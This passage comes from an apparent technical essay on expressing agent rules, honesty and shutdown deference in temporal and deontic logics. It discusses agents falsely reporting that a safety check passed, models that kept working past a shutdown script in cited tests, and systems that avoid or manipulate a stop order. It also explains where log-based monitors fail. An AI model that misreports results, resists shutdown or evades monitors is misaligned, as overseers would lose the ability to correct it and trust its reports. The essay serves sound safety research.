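In the second row, the agency collected only personal information and destroyed it, which the act excuses. The fourth formula rejects this log because the agency did *not* collect medical information. In the last row, the agency obtained a court order and never used it, and the second formula counts that as a violation. But *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) points out that nobody can violate a permission.

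The replacement formulas still need some care, because if *destroy* means only that the agency destroyed the data, it could read everything first and still count as weakly compliant. Alechina and colleagues suggest requiring (¬read) U destroy instead, and note that a real law would probably set a time limit.

### What each side showed

Governatori had already conceded that his paradox defeats one formalisation rather than LTL itself. He also agreed that F is a poor way to express permission, but saw no better candidate in LTL. He expected the reply that people could work out which traces comply and write formulas to match, but considered that approach useless because they would have to do the legal reasoning first.

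That objection is too strong. A monitor can apply Alechina and colleagues' formulas to logs that nobody had in mind when writing them, so the formulas are not a list of approved traces. Their reply succeeds on the question of which traces comply with this act.

However, Governatori is right about the legal reasoning. Section 3 refers to whatever permission Section 1 grants. Alechina and colleagues worked out that this permission depends on a court order, and wrote Section 3 as a ban on medical collection without one. Their formula no longer shows the link between the sections. If parliament later allowed personal collection with the subject's consent, Section 3 would automatically extend to the new case, but someone would have to revise the formulas or change what *order* means.

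A long law can contain many such links. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, studied US rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, and another exempts source plasma. These are easy to merge into "test every donation except source plasma". But the full testing rule has six exceptions, some with their own qualifications, and other rules refer back to it. Merging all of these can produce a formula exponentially larger than the original rules. Dinesh and colleagues instead extend LTL so that one rule can refer to the conclusions of another. In their system, no trace can violate a permission, and a permission matters only as an exception to some obligation.

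### Duties in force, broken and made good

Even a formula that classifies every trace correctly doesn't represent duties. Compare part of the weakly compliant formula with the confirmation rule for refunds:

- G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy)
- G(refund → F confirm)

Both formulas have the form "whenever this happens, that must follow". Nothing in them shows that issuing a refund is routine while collecting personal information without an order is a breach. For some purposes this doesn't matter. Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, define compliance as a trace satisfying a formula, and say that they ignore obligations and duties.

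Permission is even harder to find in a trace, because it concerns what somebody could have done without breaking a rule, whether or not they did it. *A temporal logic of normative systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2009) adapts a logic for comparing many possible courses of events. It replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with "obligatory" and "permissible" under a given set of norms.

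Adding an operator for "obligatory" doesn't solve everything either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives four statements about a promise to meet a friend. You ought to keep the promise. It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise. You don't keep it. In standard deontic logic, the first two imply that you ought not to apologise, and the last two imply that you ought to. The logic doesn't allow both, so statements that seem consistent produce a contradiction. Governatori says his privacy paradox also arises in standard deontic logic.

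Newer logics handle these cases by recording when a duty applies and whether somebody has broken it. In DeoTEL, a temporal deontic logic that Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) present in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Oᶠ p means that p is obligatory and true, so the duty is fulfilled. Oᵛ p means that p is obligatory and false, so the duty is violated. One of their examples is a pandemic rule:

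G(Oᵛ q → Aₘ f)

Here q means staying in quarantine, f means paying a fine, and m marks the end of the month. Anyone who violates the duty to quarantine must then pay the fine by the end of the month. DeoTEL also lets an explicit permission override a default duty, for instance when an emergency allows somebody to leave quarantine. A later event, such as the end of the lockdown, can cancel a duty altogether.

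*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) assigns each obligation a status such as active, fulfilled or violated, and an obligation without a deadline never becomes violated. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) gives each agent its own "ought" operator, which is useful when one party's breach creates a duty for another. Under the EU AI Act, for example, if a body that assesses AI systems stops meeting its requirements, a public authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

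Soldà and colleagues prove that a fragment of DeoTEL large enough for all their examples has a compact encoding in LTL, with extra propositions for facts such as "quarantine is obligatory". LTL can therefore record which duties are in force, but the rules for when a duty begins, ends or gives way to an exception come from the deontic logic.

### An agent that deletes a file

Suppose a company tells its agent, "Never delete files without approval; if you do, restore them and report it." A monitor can enforce the ban by blocking unapproved deletions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a policy system for language agents that includes a similar ban on deleting user records. The instruction to restore and report matters when a deletion gets past the monitor, perhaps because the agent ran a script that removed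 files as a side effect.

Let *breach* mean that the agent deleted a file without approval. The instruction then becomes two formulas:

- **Ban:** G ¬breach
- **Remedy:** G(breach → (F restore ∧ F report))

| Log | Ban | Remedy | Ban ∧ remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lookup* | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| *breach*, *restore*, *report* | violated | satisfied | violated |
| *breach*, *lookup* | violated | violated | violated |

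A single verdict on the whole instruction gives the agent that repaired the damage the same result as the one that carried on without repairing it. If the company checks only the remedy, an agent that deletes and restores files every day does as well as one that never deletes any. The company needs both verdicts, which requires a labelling function that marks breach and repair separately. A check of which files exist at the end of the session can't distinguish the first log from the second.

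Combining the formulas also loses the remedy during the run. Progression rewrites a formula after each step, so an unapproved deletion turns the ban into False. This makes the whole conjunction False, and the duties to restore and report disappear just when the agent needs a reminder of them. If the monitor keeps the formulas separate, the remedy becomes F restore ∧ F report, plus the original rule for later breaches, and the harness can put that in the prompt.

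*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) explicitly links a breach to its remedy. It uses LDLf, which extends LTLf with the full power of regular expressions and lets one rule refer to the status of another. Its simplest pattern is "if the ban is permanently violated, the remedy must hold". A remedy that came before the breach satisfies this pattern, so a report the agent filed in the morning would excuse a deletion that afternoon. A second version requires the remedy to come after the violation.

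Even the second version can miss repeated breaches. The first unapproved deletion permanently violates the ban, so later deletions don't change its status. On the log *breach*, *restore*, *report*, *breach*, the first repair satisfies the pattern although the agent never restored the second file. The remedy formula in the table detects this failure because it applies to every breach. As with refunds and confirmations, though, one restoration can count for two deletions unless the labelling function matches each restoration to its file.

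AgenticRei attaches duties to actions it permits. For instance, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the company's chief information security officer. The system records the duty before it returns the tool's result, and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the system can guarantee only that it issues the duty, not that the agent will carry it out. The duty to restore a file has the same limitation. The duty to report also has another limitation, because a label for "the agent sent a report" doesn't establish that the report was true.

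### When rules conflict

Suppose the agent deletes a customer's file without approval, and the customer then demands that the company erase the file for good. The remedy requires the agent to restore the file, but the erasure rule forbids restoring it. After the demand, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation satisfies both. ContrAgent's check for contradictory contracts wouldn't reveal this conflict in advance, because an agent that never deletes a file without approval can obey both rules.

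De Giacomo and colleagues detect such conflicts by monitoring the rules together as well as separately. They can also give one rule priority, using a formula that requires the preferred rule to hold once the rules can no longer be satisfied together. If the company prefers erasure, the agent satisfies this formula by leaving the file deleted. The separate monitor for the remedy will still report a violation at the end of the session, unless the company also cancels the duty to restore.

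AgenticRei sets priorities between named rules. In one example, an agent may not make high-value payments on its own, but a higher-priority rule permits them with treasury approval. An approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, which a separate rule waives for exempt customers. The system logs every decision with the rule that produced it, so an auditor can see which exception applied.

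Weights can settle conflicts more gradually, much like the weighted compliance scores used in training. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, treat a norm as an LTL formula with a weight. Without weights, their planner would look for the behaviour most likely to satisfy all the norms at once. If the norms conflict, that probability is zero for every behaviour, so the planner cannot rank them. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent suspend a norm at any step, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight.

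Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has a norm against letting people get hurt, with a weight of 40,000, and one against getting damaged itself, with a weight of 200. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1. If later penalties aren't discounted, suspending the first norm for one step adds the same penalty as suspending the second for 200 steps. Enough small breaches can therefore outweigh a serious one, which a strict order of priority would not allow. Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe such an order, in which weights only decide between norms of the same rank.

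## Honesty about a failed check

A duty to report a problem doesn't achieve much if the agent's report is false. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to run a safety check, concludes that the system failed it, and tells its supervisor the opposite. The supervisor might then authorise something dangerous. (This is not the team that built ContrAgent.)

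### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define truthfulness and honesty separately. Suppose somebody asks an agent about Y, the result of the check. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given its observations o:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

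Here P stands for the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. In one of their examples, a football referee follows his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time but are mistaken on this occasion, so his call is honest but not truthful. An agent's report can also be truthful but dishonest, for example if the agent misreads a passed check as failed and reports a pass anyway because it wants to finish the task.

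Xiao, Wu and colleagues define an "honesty bug" that a software tester could look for. It occurs when an agent that has to communicate faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgment at that moment. Bluffing in a game such as Werewolf doesn't count, because the game allows it. Citing a non-existent paper doesn't count either if the model judges the paper to be real. The definition also leaves out omissions, implied claims and overstated confidence.

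### Two agents with the same log

Suppose the safety check prints 200 lines of output, with a failure on line 140. Two agents run it and write "The safety check passed." One overlooked line 140 and believes its report. The other noticed the failure and is lying. If the log records only tool calls, results and messages, both agents have the same trace.

The two agents' traces are identical, so any formula has the same truth value for both, although only one agent is honest. No formula over the logged events can therefore hold for exactly the honest runs. A richer language than LTL doesn't help, because variables, counters and unlimited memory only let a rule distinguish more pairs of traces that differ. The argument also applies to reward machines, other programs and language models that judge a run from the log alone.

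This rules out a test that uses only the log and is right about every possible agent, but the log can still provide evidence of a lie. For example, a lie becomes more plausible if an agent has reported 500 earlier failures correctly and then misreports one just before a deadline. The conclusion also depends on what the log contains, since we might be able to tell the agents apart if it included their reasoning.

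The argument is even weaker for a single known model. If the log contains every word the model read and wrote, then the log and the model's fixed weights determine its internal activations. If the model's beliefs consist in those activations, some function of the full text would identify its lies. But finding that function would require knowing what the model believes, and each new model would need its own.

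Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. If an agent never misread the output of a check, any false report of that output would be a lie, and we could detect it by comparing the report with the log. Today's agents do misread output, so a false report could also be a mistake.

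Friedl and colleagues also prove that perfect feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent if the training method doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others. In their example, developers train an agent to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. The agent could learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineer will say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both policies get perfect scores. They give different answers only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. Training an agent on a compliance score has the same problem, because the score also depends only on behaviour.

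### A rule for reported results

A company can still check whether the report matches the log. The simplest rule is (¬claim_pass) W pass, which forbids the agent to claim a pass before the check has passed once. Like the approval rule, it never expires, so a pass on Monday would cover a false claim on Friday. A better version uses the past operator "since" (S). The formula φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after it:

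G(claim_pass → ((¬fail ∧ ¬change) S pass))

Whenever the agent claims that a check passed, the check must have passed earlier, and since then it must not have failed and the code must not have changed. This is a safety property, and a monitor that reads outgoing messages could stop a false report before the supervisor sees it. The labels *pass* and *fail* come directly from the tool's output. Recognising *claim_pass* in free text needs a classifier, unless the company makes the agent report results in a fixed form.

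*AgentLTL* provides a predicate for this, which holds if a given tool returned a given result. But *AgentLTL* evaluates the predicate over the whole trace, so a pass that came after the claim would also satisfy it. A separate condition is needed to require that the pass came before the claim.

The table tests the "since" rule on five cases. "Honest" here means only that the agent's words match its judgment.

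| Case | Latest check | Agent's judgment | Agent's message | Rule | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | failed | failed | "The check passed." | violated | no | no |
| Honest mistake | failed | passed | "The check passed." | violated | no | yes |
| Lie that happens to be true | passed | failed | "The check passed." | satisfied | yes | no |
| Misleading truth | failed | failed | "Yesterday's check passed." | satisfied | yes | yes |
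| Omission | failed | failed | "The release notes are ready." | satisfied | yes | yes |

In every row, the rule's verdict depends on whether the agent's report is true. The rule therefore treats a lying agent and a mistaken one alike, and it misses a lie that happens to be true.

The last two messages leave the supervisor unaware of the failure. A disclosure rule, G(fail → F report_fail), catches both. It has the same form as the confirmation rule, so a monitor can't declare a violation until the session ends. The agent could also satisfy the rule while burying the failure in a long report. If a company mainly wants its supervisors to know the results, it could have the harness send the results instead of the agent.

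Neither rule helps with a claim that can't be checked against a logged result. If the agent writes "I looked for other hazards and found none worth mentioning", no tool output shows whether the agent had noticed one.

### What trace grounding accepts

*AgentLTL* tested a broader rule, trace grounding, by asking three models where particular functions or classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, with ten questions per repository. The rule required every file path and identifier in the answer to appear in a file that the agent had opened, not just in a directory listing.

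The default prompt told the models to read the code and not rely on memory. A stricter prompt told them to state only what they had read, and otherwise to say they didn't know. The experiment produced 1,917 valid traces. Each row below shows the percentage of one model's answers that fell into each of four groups.

| Model | Prompt | Passed, correct | Passed, not correct | Failed, correct | Failed, not correct |
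|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | default | 3.4 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | strict | 4.1 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | default | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | strict | 0.3 | 3.4 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | default | 0.0 | 1.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | strict | 3.4 | 9.7 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

Overall, the rule accepted 20.9% of answers, but only about 2% of all answers were both accepted and correct. Refusals explain part of this gap, because "I don't know" names nothing and so satisfies the rule automatically. With the strict prompt, refusals made up 91.7% of the accepted answers from Qwen3.5-397B, 71.4% of those from Gemma-4-31B and 16.0% of those from Qwen3.5-9B. A refusal can be honest, and the strict prompt invited refusals, but the rule would also accept one from an agent that had found the function and denied it.

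Most of the accepted answers came from Qwen3.5-9B and were wrong. The model would open a file and name it as the function's location, although the function was somewhere else. The file had appeared in the trace, so the answer satisfied the rule.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also read each trace and judged whether it supported every claim in the answer. It accepted only 6.4% of answers. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of traces, but because both reject most answers, they would agree on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

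*AgentLTL* concludes that the judge treated grounding as necessary but not sufficient, but that doesn't fit the figures. If the judge had accepted only answers that passed the rule, the judge and the rule would have agreed on 85.5% of traces. The reported agreement implies that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule.

Grounding is also a poor proxy for honesty. A model that correctly remembers a file path from its training and reports it may be sincere, but its answer counts as ungrounded. The false report "safety_check passed" counts as grounded, because the only name it contains, safety_check, appears in the output that records the failure.

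### Adding thoughts to the log

*AgentLTL*'s traces leave out the model's written reasoning. In a second example from Xiao, Wu and colleagues, the log records a failed test and the agent's reasoning says "One test failed; the suite did not pass." The agent then reports that all tests passed. If we label such judgments in the reasoning as *judge_fail* and *judge_pass*, a formula can detect the conflict:

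G(claim_pass → ¬((¬judge_pass) S judge_fail))

Under the formula, the agent may not claim a pass if its latest recorded judgment was a failure. An agent that changes its mind before reporting doesn't violate this rule, so the formula matches the definition of an honesty bug. If the log contains the false report but no reasoning, Xiao, Wu and colleagues call the report factually incorrect and its honesty "inconclusive". The end of the session resolves a monitor's "undecided" verdict but not this one.

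The formula is reliable only if the written reasoning reflects the model's judgment, and two agents could write the same reasoning while only one of them means it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues cite a case in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data to an outside server although its reasoning described answering without any tool calls. They accept only the original reasoning as direct evidence, but some commercial services provide only a summary or nothing. They also advise against training models on what such a detector finds, since this could teach models to hide their reasoning.

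### Belief operators

Logicians have long had languages for talking about belief. Epistemic temporal logic adds an operator for knowledge to the temporal ones, and doxastic logic does the same for belief. In the standard reading, B p ("the agent believes p") is true when p holds in every situation the agent considers possible. Writing p for "the check passed", the honesty rule becomes

G(claim_pass → B p)

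This formula captures what we want because it allows honest mistakes and rules out lies, including lies that happen to be true. The operator must be belief because knowledge implies truth, so with a knowledge operator an honest mistake would count as a violation.

But evaluating B p requires a list of the situations the agent considers possible. Herd and colleagues note that researchers have typically used such logics to verify formal models of agents, in which the designer specifies what each agent can tell apart. A language agent has no such specification. One option is to say that an agent can't distinguish two situations if its transcript is the same in both. But the agent that overlooked line 140 and the agent that noticed it have identical transcripts, so the logic assigns them identical beliefs and the problem returns.

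Subjective LTL, Herd and colleagues' logic with graded labels, also needs the agent's degrees of belief as input, and they have tried it only on synthetic traces. A monitor could estimate those degrees from the evidence in the log, but the estimates would reflect what the evidence supports rather than what the agent concluded from it. Belief operators improve the formula, but they leave the labelling function with the difficult task of labelling beliefs.

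### Asking the model separately

Another way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with 1,500 test cases, each built around a factual statement:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model an incentive to say something false, for example while drafting a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
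3. A judge model works out which position each answer takes, and a program compares the pressured answer with the neutral ones.

The pressured answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers and the neutral answers agree with one another. Evasive answers, omissions and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies. For a yes-or-no fact, the verdict depends on comparing six runs, so it is a hyperproperty and no formula over one trace could express it.

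Two agents that tell the same falsehood under pressure may well answer the neutral questions differently, which would show which one is lying and which is mistaken. If their neutral answers are also identical, MASK can't tell them apart. How much that matters depends on what a belief is. Friedl and colleagues distinguish theories that treat beliefs as internal representations from theories that treat them as patterns of behaviour. If beliefs are patterns of behaviour, enough runs would eventually settle what the agent believes, but if they are internal representations, an agent could lie consistently in every conversation.

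People labelled 150 of the cases by hand, and their final verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. GPT-4o's later admissions and denials of lying agreed with the verdicts 83.6% of the time. The benchmark's original model scores are out of date. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% for honesty, while the report's own coding model scored about 45%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% without retraining, by adjusting its internal activations as it wrote.

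MASK checks one statement per case, so it misses lies about anything else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) had a model read the full transcripts, which often found lies in cases that MASK labelled honest. The paper describes this as less serious for comparing models than for identifying particular lies. A company investigating one safety report needs to identify a particular lie.

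In some MASK cases, the relevant facts are in the model's instructions rather than its training data. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK doesn't test the model's beliefs in these cases because the model already has the facts. A failed check is also in the agent's context. If a tester assumed that the agent therefore knew about it, an agent that overlooked line 140 would count as a liar.

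### Detectors that infer beliefs

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) presents a more flexible detector, a model that compares the pressured statement with five answers to neutral questions without being told what the target model believes. On MASK's factual cases, it reached an F1 score of 0.978, compared with 0.780 for the researchers' own version of the MASK procedure. Telling the detector the belief improved its performance very little, so it seems to have inferred the belief well. However, the target was Gemma-2-2B, a very small model that may be easier to read than a frontier agent.

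Most of the detector's false alarms on one group of cases arose because the detector and MASK's judge applied different standards for what counts as a claim. When a user's draft contained a falsehood and the model continued it, the detector labeled the continuation a lie, while MASK's judge often labeled it as not committing either way. It would be similarly unclear whether an agent that fills in a report template beginning "All checks passed" is claiming that they did.

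Other researchers examine the model's activations. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model whether it lied in its last message and applies a classifier to its activations as it answers yes or no. The training examples include models that lie and then deny it, so the classifier doesn't rely on the answer being true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tries a variant called an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text behind them. The researchers used it only on models that denied having a hidden goal, because it takes far more compute to run than a simple classifier.

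Training or testing these detectors requires examples of lies, and somebody has to decide what the model believed in each. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the model's "default belief", meaning what it says as an ordinary assistant in five out of five attempts, with no incentive to lie. It discards questions that the assistant gets wrong, which makes the labels cleaner but also removes honest mistakes. In the case of the failed check, a detector would have to tell such mistakes apart from lies.

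When the agent is asked also matters in a long task. Xiao, Wu and colleagues point out that a later answer may reflect a revised judgment, and that asking may itself change how the system behaves. A harness could avoid some of this by copying the agent's context just before the report and neutrally asking the copy whether the check passed, while the original run continues undisturbed. But the copy might notice line 140 only because it was asked.

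### What the listener relies on

The misleading truth and the omission both count as honest in the table, which many people would find wrong. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) rejects the definition behind that classification. It defines an act as honest towards someone insofar as the act gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together.

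In a borrowed example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Her answer is dishonest because it gives John less information than his question calls for. Answering "Yesterday's check passed" is dishonest in the same way if the supervisor wants to know whether the system is safe now.

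The speaker also has to consider what the listener will do with the answer. In another example, Norma believes it won't rain because of a weather report. That is enough for her to tell a friend to leave an umbrella at home, but if the friend is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, she should mention her doubts. By the earlier definition, an agent that thinks there is a 55% chance the check passed can honestly say "The check passed." On the trust-based account, it can't if it has reason to think the supervisor wouldn't rely on such weak evidence.

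A speaker's duties to the listener depend on the speaker's role. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about facts that would harm her client. A teacher who privately rejects evolution isn't dishonest when she teaches it, because the class is there to learn the science, not her opinions. This example also counts against the formula G(claim_pass → B p), since the teacher asserts things she doesn't believe. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that AI systems have no settled role. People use the same system as a friend, a legal adviser and a research assistant, sometimes within one conversation, and the standard of honesty changes with the role.

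Honesty is easier to specify for an agent with a narrow job. A company can declare that its deployment agent reports to the safety supervisor and must disclose every failed check, and following that rule is then much of what honesty requires in the role. The declaration can also cover wilful ignorance. An agent that must say only what it believes might avoid reading a check's output so that it can sincerely report knowing of no failure. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would call this dishonest even if the report is sincere. A formula can require the agent to open the results before reporting on them, but the log won't show how carefully it read them.

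The trust-based account also has a drawback. It applies honesty only to systems it makes sense to treat as persons, because we can rely on an alarm clock but can't be betrayed by one. It leaves open whether an AI system could be a person. Under this account, a company that regards its agent as a tool would ask whether the agent is reliable instead of whether it is honest. The company can partly measure reliability by comparing the agent's reports with the logged results.

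## Deference to an order to stop

A supervisor who learns that a safety check has failed may order the agent to stop. The simplest rule for that moment is that the agent takes no further action:

G(stop → X G ¬act)

Here *stop* means that the order has reached the agent, and *act* means that the agent calls a tool or sends a message. X is the weak "next" because sessions end. The rule is a safety property, so a harness that checks each call before it runs, as in *AgentLTL*, can block every call after the order, even if the model keeps issuing them.

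"No further action" is a crude definition of stopping. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that is putting up a building when the order arrives. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work safely could take days. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds the case of a system that has passed its work to other agents, which carry on after it stops. A log of the first agent's own calls would satisfy the rule even though the work continued.

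### An order that never arrives

The rule applies only after a *stop*, so a log without one satisfies it automatically. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by preventing the order from arriving.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to show that an AI system that never disobeys a shutdown order can still avoid receiving one. A human instructs a system that has a one-in-ten chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with an error, the system takes a path that loses the human 50 points. Carey first hard-codes the system to obey a shutdown order. The human can then stop a faulty system in time, and scores 0.9 points on average. Carey next adds a route around the only state in which the human can give the order. The faulty system takes that route, and the human's expected score is negative whatever she does.

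*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which all now have successors, went on to answer further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

If *stop* becomes true only when the script shuts the model down, the logs of those runs contain no *stop* and satisfy the rule. Labelling the warning as *stop* doesn't work either, because the rule would then forbid requesting the next problem, which is what triggers the shutdown. The models may also have been confused about whether to make that request. A prompt telling them to comply cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance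 in three leading models by explaining that they should shut down by requesting the next problem.

An operator could ban each known way of blocking the order, with formulas such as G ¬edit_shutdown_script and G ¬mute_operator. Soares and colleagues consider a similar remedy, in which the agent loses points for each listed kind of interference. They argue that an agent with a reason to keep running would look for a method that isn't on the list. Such methods can be hard to foresee. In an experiment they cite, one of a genetic algorithm's designs for an oscillator used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. They also think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for ways around the list, even if it will probably fail to find one.

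A list of permitted tools is stricter than a list of bans and could keep the agent away from the shutdown script. It doesn't help much with messages, because the operator needs to read the agent's reports, and a reassuring report may be enough to keep the operator from giving the order.

### What deference requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They name four minimum criteria. The agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it creates other agents. For shutdown, they add that the agent should have no incentive to bring about the shutdown order and should pursue its normal goal until the order comes.

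Carey and Everitt replace this list with three conditions, which they together call shutdown instructability. In their notation, H = 0 means that a human orders the system to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system and all its subagents have shut down.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If somebody intervened to issue the order, the system would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** The human orders a shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, shutting down has the higher expected value.
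- **Caution:** Shutting down does no harm on average.

The "do" in the first condition extends it to situations where nobody gave the order. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, under which the system never keeps running when ordered to stop. This matches the LTL rule, and it too holds trivially if no order ever comes. Caution closes a different loophole, in which the agent makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human wouldn't turn it off.

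Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the human, but such a system may still manipulate people. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would let it continue.

Researchers disagree about when an agent should defer to an order to stop. Thorstad requires it only in specified circumstances, mainly those in which the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues also forbid the agent to cause a shutdown request, because an agent that gained from being shut down might do harm to provoke one. Thorstad drops this ban, since an agent heading for disaster perhaps ought to encourage a request. A formula for his version would need a proposition that is true only in the specified circumstances, and the agent and the operator might disagree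 about whether it is true just when it matters.

A related dispute is about why an agent would defer. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat an urgent order as evidence of danger, and so would want to stop. Carey objects that this works only if the agent has a roughly correct model of what people value. Without the hard-coded rule, the faulty system in his example ignores the order because its reward function scores continuing above stopping. Operators need a stop button most when the agent's values are wrong, so deference that depends on those values is a poor backup. Thorstad's argument is more useful for predicting how often agents will resist than for designing the button.

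Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user orders. The chatbot has worked out what the user really wants, so it shuts down whenever it should. But if the user came to want simply obedience, it would still disobey. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures the user's vigilance if and only if it leaves the user at least as well off as a shutdown would, under every change in the user's values that doesn't undermine vigilance.

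The requirements differ in what would settle them:

| Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Take no action after an order | One run |
| Repair or report a broken stop button | One run |
| Shut down if an order came at any point | Possible futures |
| Keep the operator able to stop the agent and its subagents | Possible futures |
| Ensure that the human gives the order when needed | Possible futures, with their probabilities and values |
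| Make shutdown harmless on average | An average over runs that end in shutdown |
| Neither prevent nor provoke the order | A comparison of runs |
| Don't manipulate or deceive the operator | A comparison of runs, and the agent's aims |
| Otherwise do the job well | A comparison with other ways of acting |

LTL can express the first two. The second is G(broken → F(repair ∨ report)), which has the same form as the confirmation rule for refunds.

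### Whether the operator could still stop it

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes possible futures by adding "on every path from here" (A) and "on some path from here" (E) to the temporal operators. "The operator can always still stop it" then becomes

AG EF stopped

No LTL formula expresses the property that, from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to *stopped*. A system with two states is enough to prove this.

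Suppose that a system in *running* can either stay there or move to *stopped*, and that it never leaves *stopped*. AG EF stopped is true because *stopped* is reachable from both states. One trace runs forever, and every other trace runs for a while and then stops. If we delete the move from *running* to *stopped*, only the trace that runs forever remains, and AG EF stopped is false.

Suppose an LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF stopped. A system satisfies an LTL formula exactly when all its traces do. The original system satisfies AG EF stopped, so all its traces would satisfy φ, including the one that runs forever. That is the altered system's only trace, so the altered system would also satisfy φ. But AG EF stopped is false in the altered system, so φ can't exist.

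*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states the general principle that removing traces from a system never invalidates a property of single traces. The proof therefore also rules out any monitor or reward machine that evaluates one run at a time. The obvious LTL candidate, F stopped, is too strong because it requires every run to stop.

For an agent, deleting the exit could mean disconnecting the stop button. If nobody presses the button during a session, the log may be the same whether or not the button works.

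AG EF stopped still permits too much, because the path to *stopped* may depend on the agent's consent. Suppose the system stops only if the operator presses the button and the agent accepts. A path to *stopped* always exists, but the agent can refuse for ever. Strategic logics such as alternating-time temporal logic deal with this by naming who can bring an outcome about:

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F stopped

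This formula requires that the operator always have a strategy that leads to *stopped* whatever the agent does, so it is false for the agent with a veto. But it is true for an agent that leaves the button alone and talks the operator out of pressing it, since she could still press it. She can have a strategy without knowing when to use it, which is why Carey and Everitt also require vigilance.

Formulas in both logics refer to paths the system didn't take, so checking them requires a model of the system that lists the possible moves from each state, not just a log. An engineer could write such a model for the harness, which is ordinary code, and use it to prove that the operator's signal always ends the control loop. It would be much harder to model everything a language model might do on every server it can reach.

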